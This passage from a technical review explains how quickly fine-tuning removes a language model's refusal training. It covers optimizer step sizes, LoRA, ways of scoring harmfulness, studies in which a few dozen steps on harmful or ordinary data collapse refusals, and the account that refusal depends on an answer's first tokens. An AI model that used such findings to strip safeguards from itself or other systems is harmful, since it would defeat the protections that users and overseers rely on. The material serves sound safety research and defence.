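# How quickly fine-tuning changes a language model's safety behaviour in its first few dozen gradient steps

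## What a gradient step does and how safety is measured along the way

Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained language model on new data, usually a small set of examples. Developers use it to fit a general model to a task, and companies such as OpenAI sell it as a service for models whose weights they keep private. It can also weaken a chat model's training to refuse harmful requests, and researchers disagree about how soon this happens. Some find that a model stops refusing after about five weight updates, while others find that broad bad behaviour, on subjects far from the training data, appears only once the model has learned its new task.

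Both findings use the gradient step as their unit, which is one update of the model's weights, computed from one batch of training examples. Five steps in one experiment can be a very different amount of training from five steps in another, so it helps to know what happens in a step before comparing counts.

### From a training example to an update

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a target answer. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these along the target gives the probability of the whole answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it for a system prompt $s$, a user message $u$, a target answer $a$ and model weights $\theta$:

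$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i; \theta)$$

A target token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.001 adds 6.9. An answer that the model would almost never give therefore starts with a high loss. The prompt's tokens add nothing because the sum covers only the answer.

The gradient of this loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. At each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the gradient of their loss. A rule called the optimizer turns that gradient into weight changes, which are scaled by the learning rate. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, so the number of steps is the number of batches in an epoch times the number of epochs.

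Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10 harmful examples for 5 epochs. Each epoch was a single batch of 10, so the run took 5 gradient steps. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained on 5,400 code examples for one epoch in batches of 128. That took 43 steps, made up of 42 full batches and a final batch of 24.

### Why the first steps can be large

In plain gradient descent the update is the learning rate times the gradient, so a weak gradient moves the weights only slightly. Most language-model fine-tuning uses Adam or its close variant AdamW, which behave differently. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

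$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero, which would bias them toward zero, so Adam divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ to get corrected values $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. It then changes the weight by $-\eta\,\hat m_t/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

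At the first step the averages contain a single gradient. After the correction $\hat m_1 = g$ and $\hat v_1 = g^2$, so the ratio is $g/|g|$, which is plus or minus one. Every weight with a gradient well above $\varepsilon$ in magnitude moves up or down by the full learning rate. Gradient entries of 0.5 and 0.0005 produce moves of the same length, and multiplying the loss by a hundred does not change these moves. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) treats early Adam training as gradient descent that uses only the signs of the gradient, and found that fine-tuning with this rule performed comparably to Adam on its language tasks.

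At the learning rate Qi and colleagues used, $\eta = 0.00005$, the first step shifts a typical weight by 0.00005, and five steps can shift it by roughly 0.00025 at most. Each change is tiny, but the model has about seven billion weights, and each one moves in the direction that lowers the loss on the same ten examples. To a first approximation, the loss falls by $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute values of all the gradient entries. That sum can be large even when each entry is small, because it has billions of terms.

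Later steps are often shorter, because successive gradients that disagree cancel in $m$ while their squares still accumulate in $v$. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, showed that if successive gradients are independent noise, early updates are longer than the eventual ones by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+\beta_1^t)/(1-\beta_1^t)}$. With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this factor is 4.4 at step 1, about 2 at step 5 and 1.1 at step 20. They ran their experiments on a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict any fine-tuning run. If every batch holds the same ten examples, the gradients probably agree much more, and the steps after the first would also stay close to full length.

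Adam's correction for starting its moving averages at zero makes the first step full-length whatever the two $\beta$ settings, unless something else shortens it. *Simplifying Adam* (Laing and Orvieto, 2025) describes this correction as a hidden learning-rate schedule that acts like a slow ramp at Adam's default settings and like an early spike at $\beta_1=\beta_2=0.95$. But the correction factor multiplies the uncorrected ratio $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, which starts at about 3.2 in the default case and 0.22 in the other, so the product at step 1 is one in both.

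Warmup usually keeps the first steps small. The learning rate starts near zero and rises, normally in a straight line, to its target over a set number of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 100 warmup steps as typical for a supervised fine-tune of 2,000 steps. Under that schedule, the first five learning rates are 1% to 5% of the target and add up to 0.15 of one full step, compared with five full steps without warmup. By step 43 the total is about 9.5 full steps instead of 43. The first few dozen steps can therefore fall entirely within the warmup.

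It is less clear why warmup helps, but under both proposed explanations the early updates are the risky ones. *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond* (2019) reports that without warmup the distribution of gradients becomes distorted within the first ten updates. The older explanation is that Adam has seen too few gradients by then to scale its steps well. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) instead attributes the problem to a loss surface that curves too sharply at the start of training for a high learning rate.

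Many of the safety experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside it, so that the layer computes with $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The rank $r$ sets how thin the matrices are, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, explain the standard initialization, in which $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so $BA = 0$ and training begins exactly at the original model. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and the model would never learn.

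Because $B$ starts at zero, the gradient for $A$ is zero at the first step and only $B$ moves. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the constant $\alpha$, the scale of the random values in $A$, and the learning rate for $B$ determine the size of the first change to the model. Changes to $A$ start to matter only as $B$ grows, so the effective learning rate rises during training even without a schedule. The company found that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times for runs under about a hundred steps, though it calls the second figure preliminary.

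The multiplier in front of $BA$ also varies between implementations. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) notes that some divide by the rank, some divide by its square root, and some don't divide at all. With $\alpha = 64$ and rank 32, dividing by the rank gives a multiplier of 2, while dividing by its square root gives 11.3. Two runs with the same listed rank, $\alpha$ and learning rate can therefore start at speeds that differ more than fivefold.

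### What safety training adds, and how researchers score its loss

A newly pretrained model continues text, and it will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers then apply instruction tuning, which is supervised training on instructions paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Among other things, these stages teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Before any further fine-tuning, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave a fully harmful answer to 0.3% of the test instructions of Qi and colleagues. The model refuses using the same weights that it uses for everything else, and later fine-tuning changes those weights directly or changes their effect through a LoRA adapter.

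Researchers track how refusals decline during training by saving copies of the model at given steps, called checkpoints, and giving each one the same harmful requests. They usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of those requests that the model answers instead of refusing. A person or a program has to judge which replies count as answers.

The method that needs the least compute is keyword matching. *PandaGuard* (2025), a test suite for attacks on language models, uses a list of openings such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A reply that begins with one scores 0, and any other reply scores 10. The keyword judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) looks for 30 refusal phrases anywhere in the reply. It always gives the same result for the same reply and needs almost no compute, even on about 215,000 replies, which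 suits a study with many checkpoints. But it checks wording and not content, so an apology followed by full instructions counts as a refusal. A polite evasion that avoids the listed phrases counts as a success for the attacker, as does gibberish if it is long enough.

A judge model, a second language model that grades the replies, can take their content into account. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the reply and a rubric, and had it score harmfulness from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of replies that score 5. However, the result depends on the choice of judge. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 completions, agreement was moderate (0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their main judge gave identical scores 94% of the time when run again on the same text. Because a judge can be very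 consistent and still differ from another judge, a curve drawn with one judge is easier to trust than a comparison between papers that used different ones.

Log-probability margins avoid sampling replies altogether. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fixes two answers in advance for each test question $q$, a bad one $a^+$ and a good one $a^-$ of similar length, and averages

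$$\log p_\theta(a^+ \mid q) - \log p_\theta(a^- \mid q)$$

over the questions. The margin is continuous, so it can register a shift after a single step, long before any sampled reply changes. Nadaf's judge model, by comparison, put its alignment scores on only about ten distinct values. But a shift in the margin need not show up as behaviour. Harmless training data spread over four subjects raised the log-probability of the bad answers by 115.2 on average, nearly as much as the 128.2 from bad data, yet the judge marked 1% of replies as misaligned in the first case and 27% in the second.

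The onset step is the first step at which a stated test can detect a change, so it depends on the measurement method. A margin and a keyword list could easily give different onset steps for the same run.

Researchers also study behaviours other than refusal. One is emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Tests for it mostly use questions that a well-behaved model would answer, so counting refusals reveals little, and researchers rely on judges and margins instead.

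### Three ways to state a dose

The amount of fine-tuning a model has received can be measured in steps, in examples or in the distance its weights have moved. Steps and examples are easy to convert into each other, and doing so already shows how widely this amount varies between experiments.

| Run | Examples and epochs | Batch size | Total steps | Examples processed by step 5 | Peak learning rate |
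|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 10 examples | 10 × 5 | 10 | 5 | 50 (the same ten, five times) | 0.00005 |
| Qi and colleagues, 100 examples | 100 × 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0.00005 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 5,400 × 1 | 128 | 43 | 640 | set per model |
| Nadaf, code runs | 6,000 × 1 | 16 | 375 | 80 | 0.00001 |

The runs in the last two rows train on nearly the same amount of insecure code, but one takes almost nine times as many steps. Step 20 comes after 2,560 examples in the first run and after 320 in the second. Counting examples instead of steps removes that mismatch but introduces another, because with Adam, a batch of 128 does not move the weights eight times as far as a batch of 16. The larger batch mainly gives a less noisy direction, so the run with small batches can move the weights further on the same data.

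Distance moved comes closest to measuring how much the model has changed. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) treats learning rate, scaling and initialisation in LoRA as different ways of changing one quantity, the size of the weight update. Choosing how to measure distance is hard, however. Kosson and colleagues built an optimizer that kept the ordinary length of each update on schedule, and training still benefited from warmup. They also measured the angle through which the weights turn and the change in the network's activations, and both captured something that length had missed. Few safety papers report any of these measures, so readers have to estimate distance from the step count, the learning rate and its schedule.

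*BLOCK-EM* (2026), a study of how to prevent emergent misalignment, contains an example of that arithmetic. Most of its runs start at a learning rate of 0.000075 and decay linearly to zero. For longer runs at a constant rate, the experimenters halved the rate to 0.0000375 to keep the total movement in the first epoch roughly the same. Without the halving, the same number of steps would have produced about twice as much movement.

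Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. They suggest that larger and less stable updates are the cause. Smaller batches also mean more steps per epoch, eight times as many at 16 as at 128, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of batch size from the effect of extra steps. The learning rate alone can have a large effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, lowering the rate to 0.03 times the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

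## The view that refusal falls within a handful of steps

Some researchers say that a very small amount of further training undoes a chat model's training to refuse harmful requests, which takes thousands and sometimes millions of examples. In the founding result, published in 2023, Qi and colleagues needed at most a hundred harmful examples to do this. They concluded that the safety training of the time made "relatively surface-level changes to the model". A common explanation is that refusal depends mostly on the first few words of an answer.

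Most of the evidence for this view concerns few examples. The evidence on few steps is thinner.

### Ten examples, five steps

Qi and colleagues studied harmful fine-tuning, or fine-tuning on examples that show the model complying with harmful requests. They used Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights are public, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. They fine-tuned each model for 5 epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples.

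The test used 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. None of these instructions appeared in the training data. GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rates below are the share of replies that received the top score of 5.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. The rate was 87.0% with 50 examples and 91.8% with 100. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples, 80.3% with 50 and 80.0% with 100.

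The three Llama-2 runs took 5, 25 and 50 steps. The step count for GPT-3.5 Turbo is unknown because OpenAI's service let the experimenters choose only the number of epochs. Five epochs on ten examples could take from 5 to 50 steps, depending on the batch size, which OpenAI controlled. The well-known figure of five steps therefore comes only from the Llama-2 run that did the least damage of the six runs.

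Even so, after five steps half of the test instructions drew a reply with the highest harm score. The average over all 330 replies was 3.58, so the other half averaged about 2.2 on a scale where 1 is the least harmful. Some of those replies were probably no longer clean refusals either.

The published figures describe the model before the first step and after the fifth, so they don't show whether refusal collapsed at step 1, declined evenly, or held until step 4. The results at 5, 25 and 50 steps come from separate runs on datasets of different sizes, not from one training path. The rate rose from 50% in the 5-step run to 80% in the 25-step run, but the model also saw five times as many different examples, and either the extra steps or the extra examples could explain the rise. The rate was the same at 50 steps as at 25, so most of the rise comes early, whatever the exact shape of the curve.

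Qi and colleagues also varied the number of epochs for the 100-example dataset and found that it made little difference. This is only coarse evidence for an early collapse, because one epoch is ten steps for Llama-2, and comparing epoch counts cannot show what happens before step 10.

The mix of data mattered as well as the amount. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. When the experimenters added 10 examples of safe behaviour to the harmful ones, the rate after fine-tuning was 72.1%, and when they added 100, it was 23.0%. Small amounts of refusal training evidently have an effect too, although 23.0% is still far above the original rate.

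### Ordinary data does damage too

In 2023, benign fine-tuning, which uses ordinary data with no harmful content, looked like a slower and weaker version of the same problem. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 for one epoch on each of two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama-2's rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Llama-2's rate also rose from 0% to 18.8% after training on a third dataset, which pairs instructions with images.

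Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, so one epoch in batches of 128 is roughly 400 steps. That is about eighty times as many steps as in the five-step run, but at a lower learning rate, and it did about a third as much damage to Llama-2's safety. The categories where safety was consistently weaker included malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Training for more epochs did not reliably increase the damage. Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting makes a model worse at tasks in general, including answering harmful requests.

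More recent work suggests that ordinary data can weaken refusal much faster than earlier results indicated. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples for 25 steps (5 epochs in batches of 20). They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests that grew out of the 2023 work, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Llama's attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen's from 7.3% to 63.6%. With 100 Dolly examples, the rates reached 66.9% for Llama and 73.6% for Qwen.

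Training on fifty times as much data did no further harm. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, or 1,250 steps, the rates were 71.2% for Llama and 57.9% for Qwen, both slightly lower than after 100 examples. The damage had levelled off by step 25. It may have done so well before then, since Guo and colleagues tested the models only at the end of each run.

The 75.4% and the 16.1% for Llama-2 come from experiments that differ in too many ways to show that newer models are more fragile. Guo and colleagues used two and a half times the learning rate and less than a sixth of the batch size. In the 2023 experiments, higher learning rates and smaller batches both tended to increase the damage.

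General ability fell as well. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, dropped from 68.6% to 55.0%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the model lost nearly a third of its margin over guessing in 25 steps on harmless data. Some of the lost safety may be part of this broader disruption. Disruption can't explain all of it, though, because Qwen lost fewer than five points on the same test and its attack success rate still rose above 60%.

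With LoRA, by contrast, about 20 steps on the same 100 examples left the attack success rate at 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen, slightly below where each had started. After 5,000 examples, Llama's rate was 44.8% and Qwen's was 9.1%. Fine-tuning with LoRA on a little ordinary data may therefore cause no early collapse in refusal.

### Conflicting examples or general drift

Guo and colleagues also tested two explanations for why ordinary data weakens refusal. The first is gradient conflict. Some harmless examples may happen to push the weights in a direction that weakens refusal, and a few of them could cause most of the weakening. The second is generic drift, in which almost any fine-tuning moves the weights away from where safety training left them.

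If conflict were the main cause, training on a dataset without the conflicting examples should be fairly safe. Guo and colleagues used two published ranking methods, A and B below, to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, and compared them with 100 random ones. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, either as Meta released it or after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 refusals.

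| Starting model | ASR, 100 random examples | ASR, least conflict (A) | ASR, least conflict (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra refusals | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra refusals | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Reducing conflict lowered the attack success rate in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 29 points, but never below 52%. In the sixth, the low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the collapse is, but that drift is enough to cause one. The results rule out a few bad outliers as the full explanation. They are weaker evidence that drift alone is enough, because even the examples with the least conflict may still conflict somewhat.

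The models in the two lower rows of the table had extra safety training, which brought the attack success rate to 0% before the fine-tuning began. This was supervised training on small datasets, far less than a company puts into a commercial model, so its collapse is weak evidence about industrial safety training. This caveat does not apply to the top row, because that model had only Meta's safety training.

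Training on the larger of the two extra datasets, about 10,000 refusals, took about 2,500 steps (five epochs in batches of 20). Twenty-five steps on harmless data then raised the attack success rate from 0% to about 60%.

Supervised fine-tuning is not the only way to lose refusals this cheaply. Reinforcement learning on a single prompt has also removed them.

### Dose against effect

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of doses in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six open models from 2024 on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, with three runs for each model and dose. They used LoRA with batches of four for three epochs, which works out at about 6, 9, 21, 39 and 75 steps. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was coherent and contained a listed refusal phrase near its start.

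Lee and colleagues counted a run as successful if the model afterwards refused at most 20% of harmful requests. By that standard, 7 of 18 runs on 5 examples succeeded, as did 11 of 18 on 10 examples and every run on 25 or more. So a handful of steps is enough for some models, but others need about twenty.

The table compares these results with the others. "Top harm score" is the harmfulness rate, and "refusals" is the share of harmful requests the model still refused, given as a range across runs.

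| Study and model | Training data | Weights trained | Steps | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful | all | 5 | top harm score | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Same | 50 harmful | all | 25 | top harm score | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| Same | 100 harmful | all | 50 | top harm score | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Same study, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful | unknown | 5 to 50 | top harm score | 1.8% | 88.8% |
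| Lee and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5 harmful | LoRA | 6 | refusals | 92–96% | 0–5% |
| Same study, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 10 harmful | LoRA | 9 | refusals | 93–94% | 5–13% |
| Same study, Tulu-3-8B | 25 harmful | LoRA | 21 | refusals | 99–100% | 1–5% |
| Same study, OLMo-2-7B | 25 harmful | LoRA | 21 | refusals | 99–100% | 10–18% |
| Same study, Qwen2.5-14B | 25 harmful | LoRA | 21 | refusals | 97–99% | 0–2% |
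| Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 ordinary | all | 25 | ASR | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Same study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 ordinary | all | 25 | ASR | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Same study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 ordinary | LoRA | about 20 | ASR | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7b-Chat | about 52,000 ordinary | all | about 400 | top harm score | 0.3% | 16.1% |

Rows from the same study are comparable, but Lee and colleagues' ranges leave out any run in which the model kept refusing more than 20% of requests. Their rows therefore make the effect look more reliable than it is near the threshold, where chance can matter a lot. For example, ten examples removed OLMo-2-13B's refusals in all three runs of the main sweep, but in none of the runs in a separately trained set.

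Comparing results across studies is harder. A model can stop using refusal phrases without giving a reply that would earn the top harm score, so a refusal rate of 5% does not imply a harmfulness rate of 95%. Step sizes also differ because the studies used different learning rates and trained different sets of weights.

The two LoRA results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct offer the most informative comparison across studies. Both runs used the same learning rate and the same ratio of α to rank. About six steps on harmful examples removed nearly all refusals, while about 20 steps on ordinary examples left safety unchanged. The batch sizes and tests differed, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. With this little training, the content of the examples seems to matter more than the number of steps.

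Almost every figure in the table comes from the end of a run. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) tracked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during training on ten harmful examples. It describes a rapid fall in which the model's internal signs of refusal weakened steadily as the attack success rate rose, which seems more like a fast, continuous decline than a single jump.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, saved checkpoints at much shorter intervals. They fine-tuned eight chat models on 9,000 harmful examples and saved 21 checkpoints per run, ten of them in the first 48 steps. But the learning rate started at zero and warmed up over the first 337 steps. The learning rates for the first 5 steps added up to only 0.03 of one step at the peak rate, and those for the first 48 steps to about 3.3. The first 48 steps therefore had a smaller total learning rate, relative to the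 peak, than five steps without warmup. Zloczower and colleagues warn that these early checkpoints do not show the least training an attacker would need.

### Are the models just small and old?

The strongest objection to this view is that nearly all the step counts come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2024. Perhaps their safety training was limited, and a larger model with more thorough training would keep refusing for many more steps.

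Training after pretraining can evidently change how many examples it takes to remove a model's refusal. Tulu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct share the same pretrained model but differ in their later training. In the sweep by Lee and colleagues, 5 examples removed refusal from the Llama model in every run, while 10 examples never did so for Tulu. But the gain was small in absolute terms, since 25 examples, or about 21 steps, were enough for both.

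"Thin" is also a poor description of some of these models. Llama-2-7b-Chat went through repeated rounds of reinforcement learning on safety data, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was a commercial product. Lee and colleagues dropped the one model that clearly fits the description, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, because it refused only 16% to 18% of harmful requests before fine-tuning.

Size offers little protection either, at least up to 70 billion parameters. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, including several from the Qwen3 family of 2025. They tried many training settings for each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered its score on a general ability test by no more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, with higher scores for replies that complied with the request specifically and convincingly. All 21 models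 scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

They then fine-tuned two larger models on 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. These are worst cases from a search over 30 training settings. They show that a few examples are enough for larger models, but do not establish that a few steps are enough.

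Newer post-training had inconsistent effects. Across the malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76, while the base version without chat training averaged 0.84. The gap arose partly because Qwen3-4B refused more often and partly because its answers were worse. In the Llama 3 family, the chat versions usually ended up more harmful than the base versions, apparently because they gave better answers to harmful requests.

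Training a model specifically to resist harmful fine-tuning can delay the loss of refusal. According to a 2025 review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, but the best withstood several hundred when other teams attacked them. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on four models at three learning rates, and after 3,375 steps all 72 defended models were more harmful than at release. One defence kept harmfulness very low on Zephyr-7B throughout, but it considerably reduced the model's general ability. Since the best defences last far longer than five steps, early collapse is not a fixed property of language models.

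None of these studies includes a model newer than Qwen3, and the only closed model among them is GPT-3.5 Turbo. The claim that refusal can fall within about twenty steps is well supported for open models of up to 14 billion parameters fine-tuned on harmful data, but applying it to the strongest models of 2026 is an extrapolation.

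## Why a few steps could be enough: refusal depends on the first words of an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An answer that opens with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with "Here are the steps" usually continues as instructions. The most common explanation for fast loss of refusal is that safety training mainly sets the odds between those two openings, so an update that shifts the odds changes the whole answer, even if it barely changes how the model continues from a given opening.

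The standard version of this idea comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety training shallow if it mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. Qi also led the 2023 study that used ten harmful examples.

### What the first words control

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%. The base model had apparently learned from ordinary text that people who start a refusal finish it.

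A harmful opening has the opposite effect. When the experimenters supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with forty tokens. Even with forty tokens, it avoided the worst kind of answer in 43% of cases, so its safety training had some effect beyond the opening.

They measured the depth of that training with KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution $p$ has moved from another, $q$:

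$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over all possible next tokens, and the result is zero if the two distributions are identical. In a set of harmful answers, the chat model's distribution differed strongly from the base model's over the first few tokens and much less after that.

Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. The example answers that people write for training almost never start to help with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model produces, and a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening to penalize.

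### Six steps, position by position

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 study, in batches of 64 with a learning rate of 0.00002. At each token position they recorded the loss, the size of the gradient, and the KL divergence from the original chat model.

Before training, the loss was far higher at the first few token positions than at later ones, because the chat model almost never begins an answer the way the harmful examples do. The gradients were also much larger at those first positions. After a few steps, the model's probabilities had changed a lot at the early positions and only slightly at the later ones. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

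This fall is steeper than in the 2023 run, where five steps on ten examples produced a rate of 50.0% with a learning rate two and a half times as high. The later run used ten times as many different examples, which may be why it did more damage with smaller updates, although the batch sizes also differed.

The link between loss and gradient comes from how a model computes probabilities. It gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the target token has probability $p$, the gradient of its loss with respect to the logits has a length between $1-p$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$. This length is at least 0.999 for a target with probability 0.001 and at most about 0.07 for one with probability 0.95. The training program then uses this gradient to compute the gradient with respect to the weights.

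With AdamW, which these runs used, large gradients do not make the first update larger, but they can change its direction. The update is computed from the sum of all tokens' gradients, so the tokens with the largest gradients have the most influence on which way each weight moves. The gradients from early tokens probably also point in more similar directions than those from later tokens, because every harmful example makes a refusal opening less likely, while the later text covers many subjects.

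Ordinary data can produce a similar pattern. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same chat model on SAMSum, a dataset of chat summaries, and on a dataset that turns questions into database queries. After only 10 steps, the attack success rate was 22.1% with SAMSum and 13.6% with the query dataset. After more than 600 steps it was 25.5% and 14.9%, so most of the increase came in the first 10. The chat model tended to open harmless answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the training answers started directly with the summary or query. The first tokens again had large gradients, and Qi and colleagues suggest that changing these friendly openings also disrupted the refusal openings.

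### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a chat model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time and with compliance 2% of the time. It goes on to give a harmful answer after 1% of the refusal openings and 90% of the compliant ones. The overall chance of a harmful answer is $0.98 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.90$, or about 3%.

Suppose that each of four updates lowers the log-odds of a refusal opening, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by the same amount, about 1.18. Each update also raises the 90% figure by half a point.

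| Updates | Chance of a refusal opening | Chance of harm after a compliant opening | Overall chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 90.0% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 90.5% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 91.0% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 91.5% | 39% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 92.0% | 65% |

The final figure would be 63% if only the opening had changed, and still 3% if only the later behaviour had. The KL divergence from the original model is 2.1 for the choice of opening and 0.002 for what follows a compliant opening.

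Each update changes the log-odds by the same amount, but the first adds 4 percentage points to the chance of harm and the fourth adds 26. The chance of harm can therefore rise slowly and then steeply without any sudden change inside the model. The measured rates rose in a similar way, by 21 points over the first two steps and 54 over the next two.

How researchers sample replies can make the climb look even steeper. Qi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which slightly favours likely tokens, and kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 60% of the probability. In the invented example, this rule would exclude the compliant opening until the third update and the refusal opening after the fourth. The measured chance of harm would be 1%, 1%, 1%, 38%, 92%, which looks like a jump even though the underlying probabilities changed smoothly.

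### Why safety training barely reaches the later tokens

Safety training uses whole refusals, so it's not obvious why its effect should fade after a few words. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) derive an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, based on how predictable text becomes once an answer is under way. They assume that after some position $t_c$ in an answer, the base model gives each correct next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small. They call this autoregressive consistency.

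Let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of the next-token probabilities $p$ with respect to the logits. After position $t_c$, its size obeys

$$\|A\|_F^2 \;\le\; 1-\|p\|^2 \;\le\; 1-(1-\epsilon)^2 \;<\; 2\epsilon$$

In other words, when one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes to the logits hardly change the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues also assume that a constant $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on a loss $L$ then changes the probabilities at any position after $t_c$ by less than

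$$\eta\, C\sqrt{2\epsilon}\;\|\nabla L\|$$

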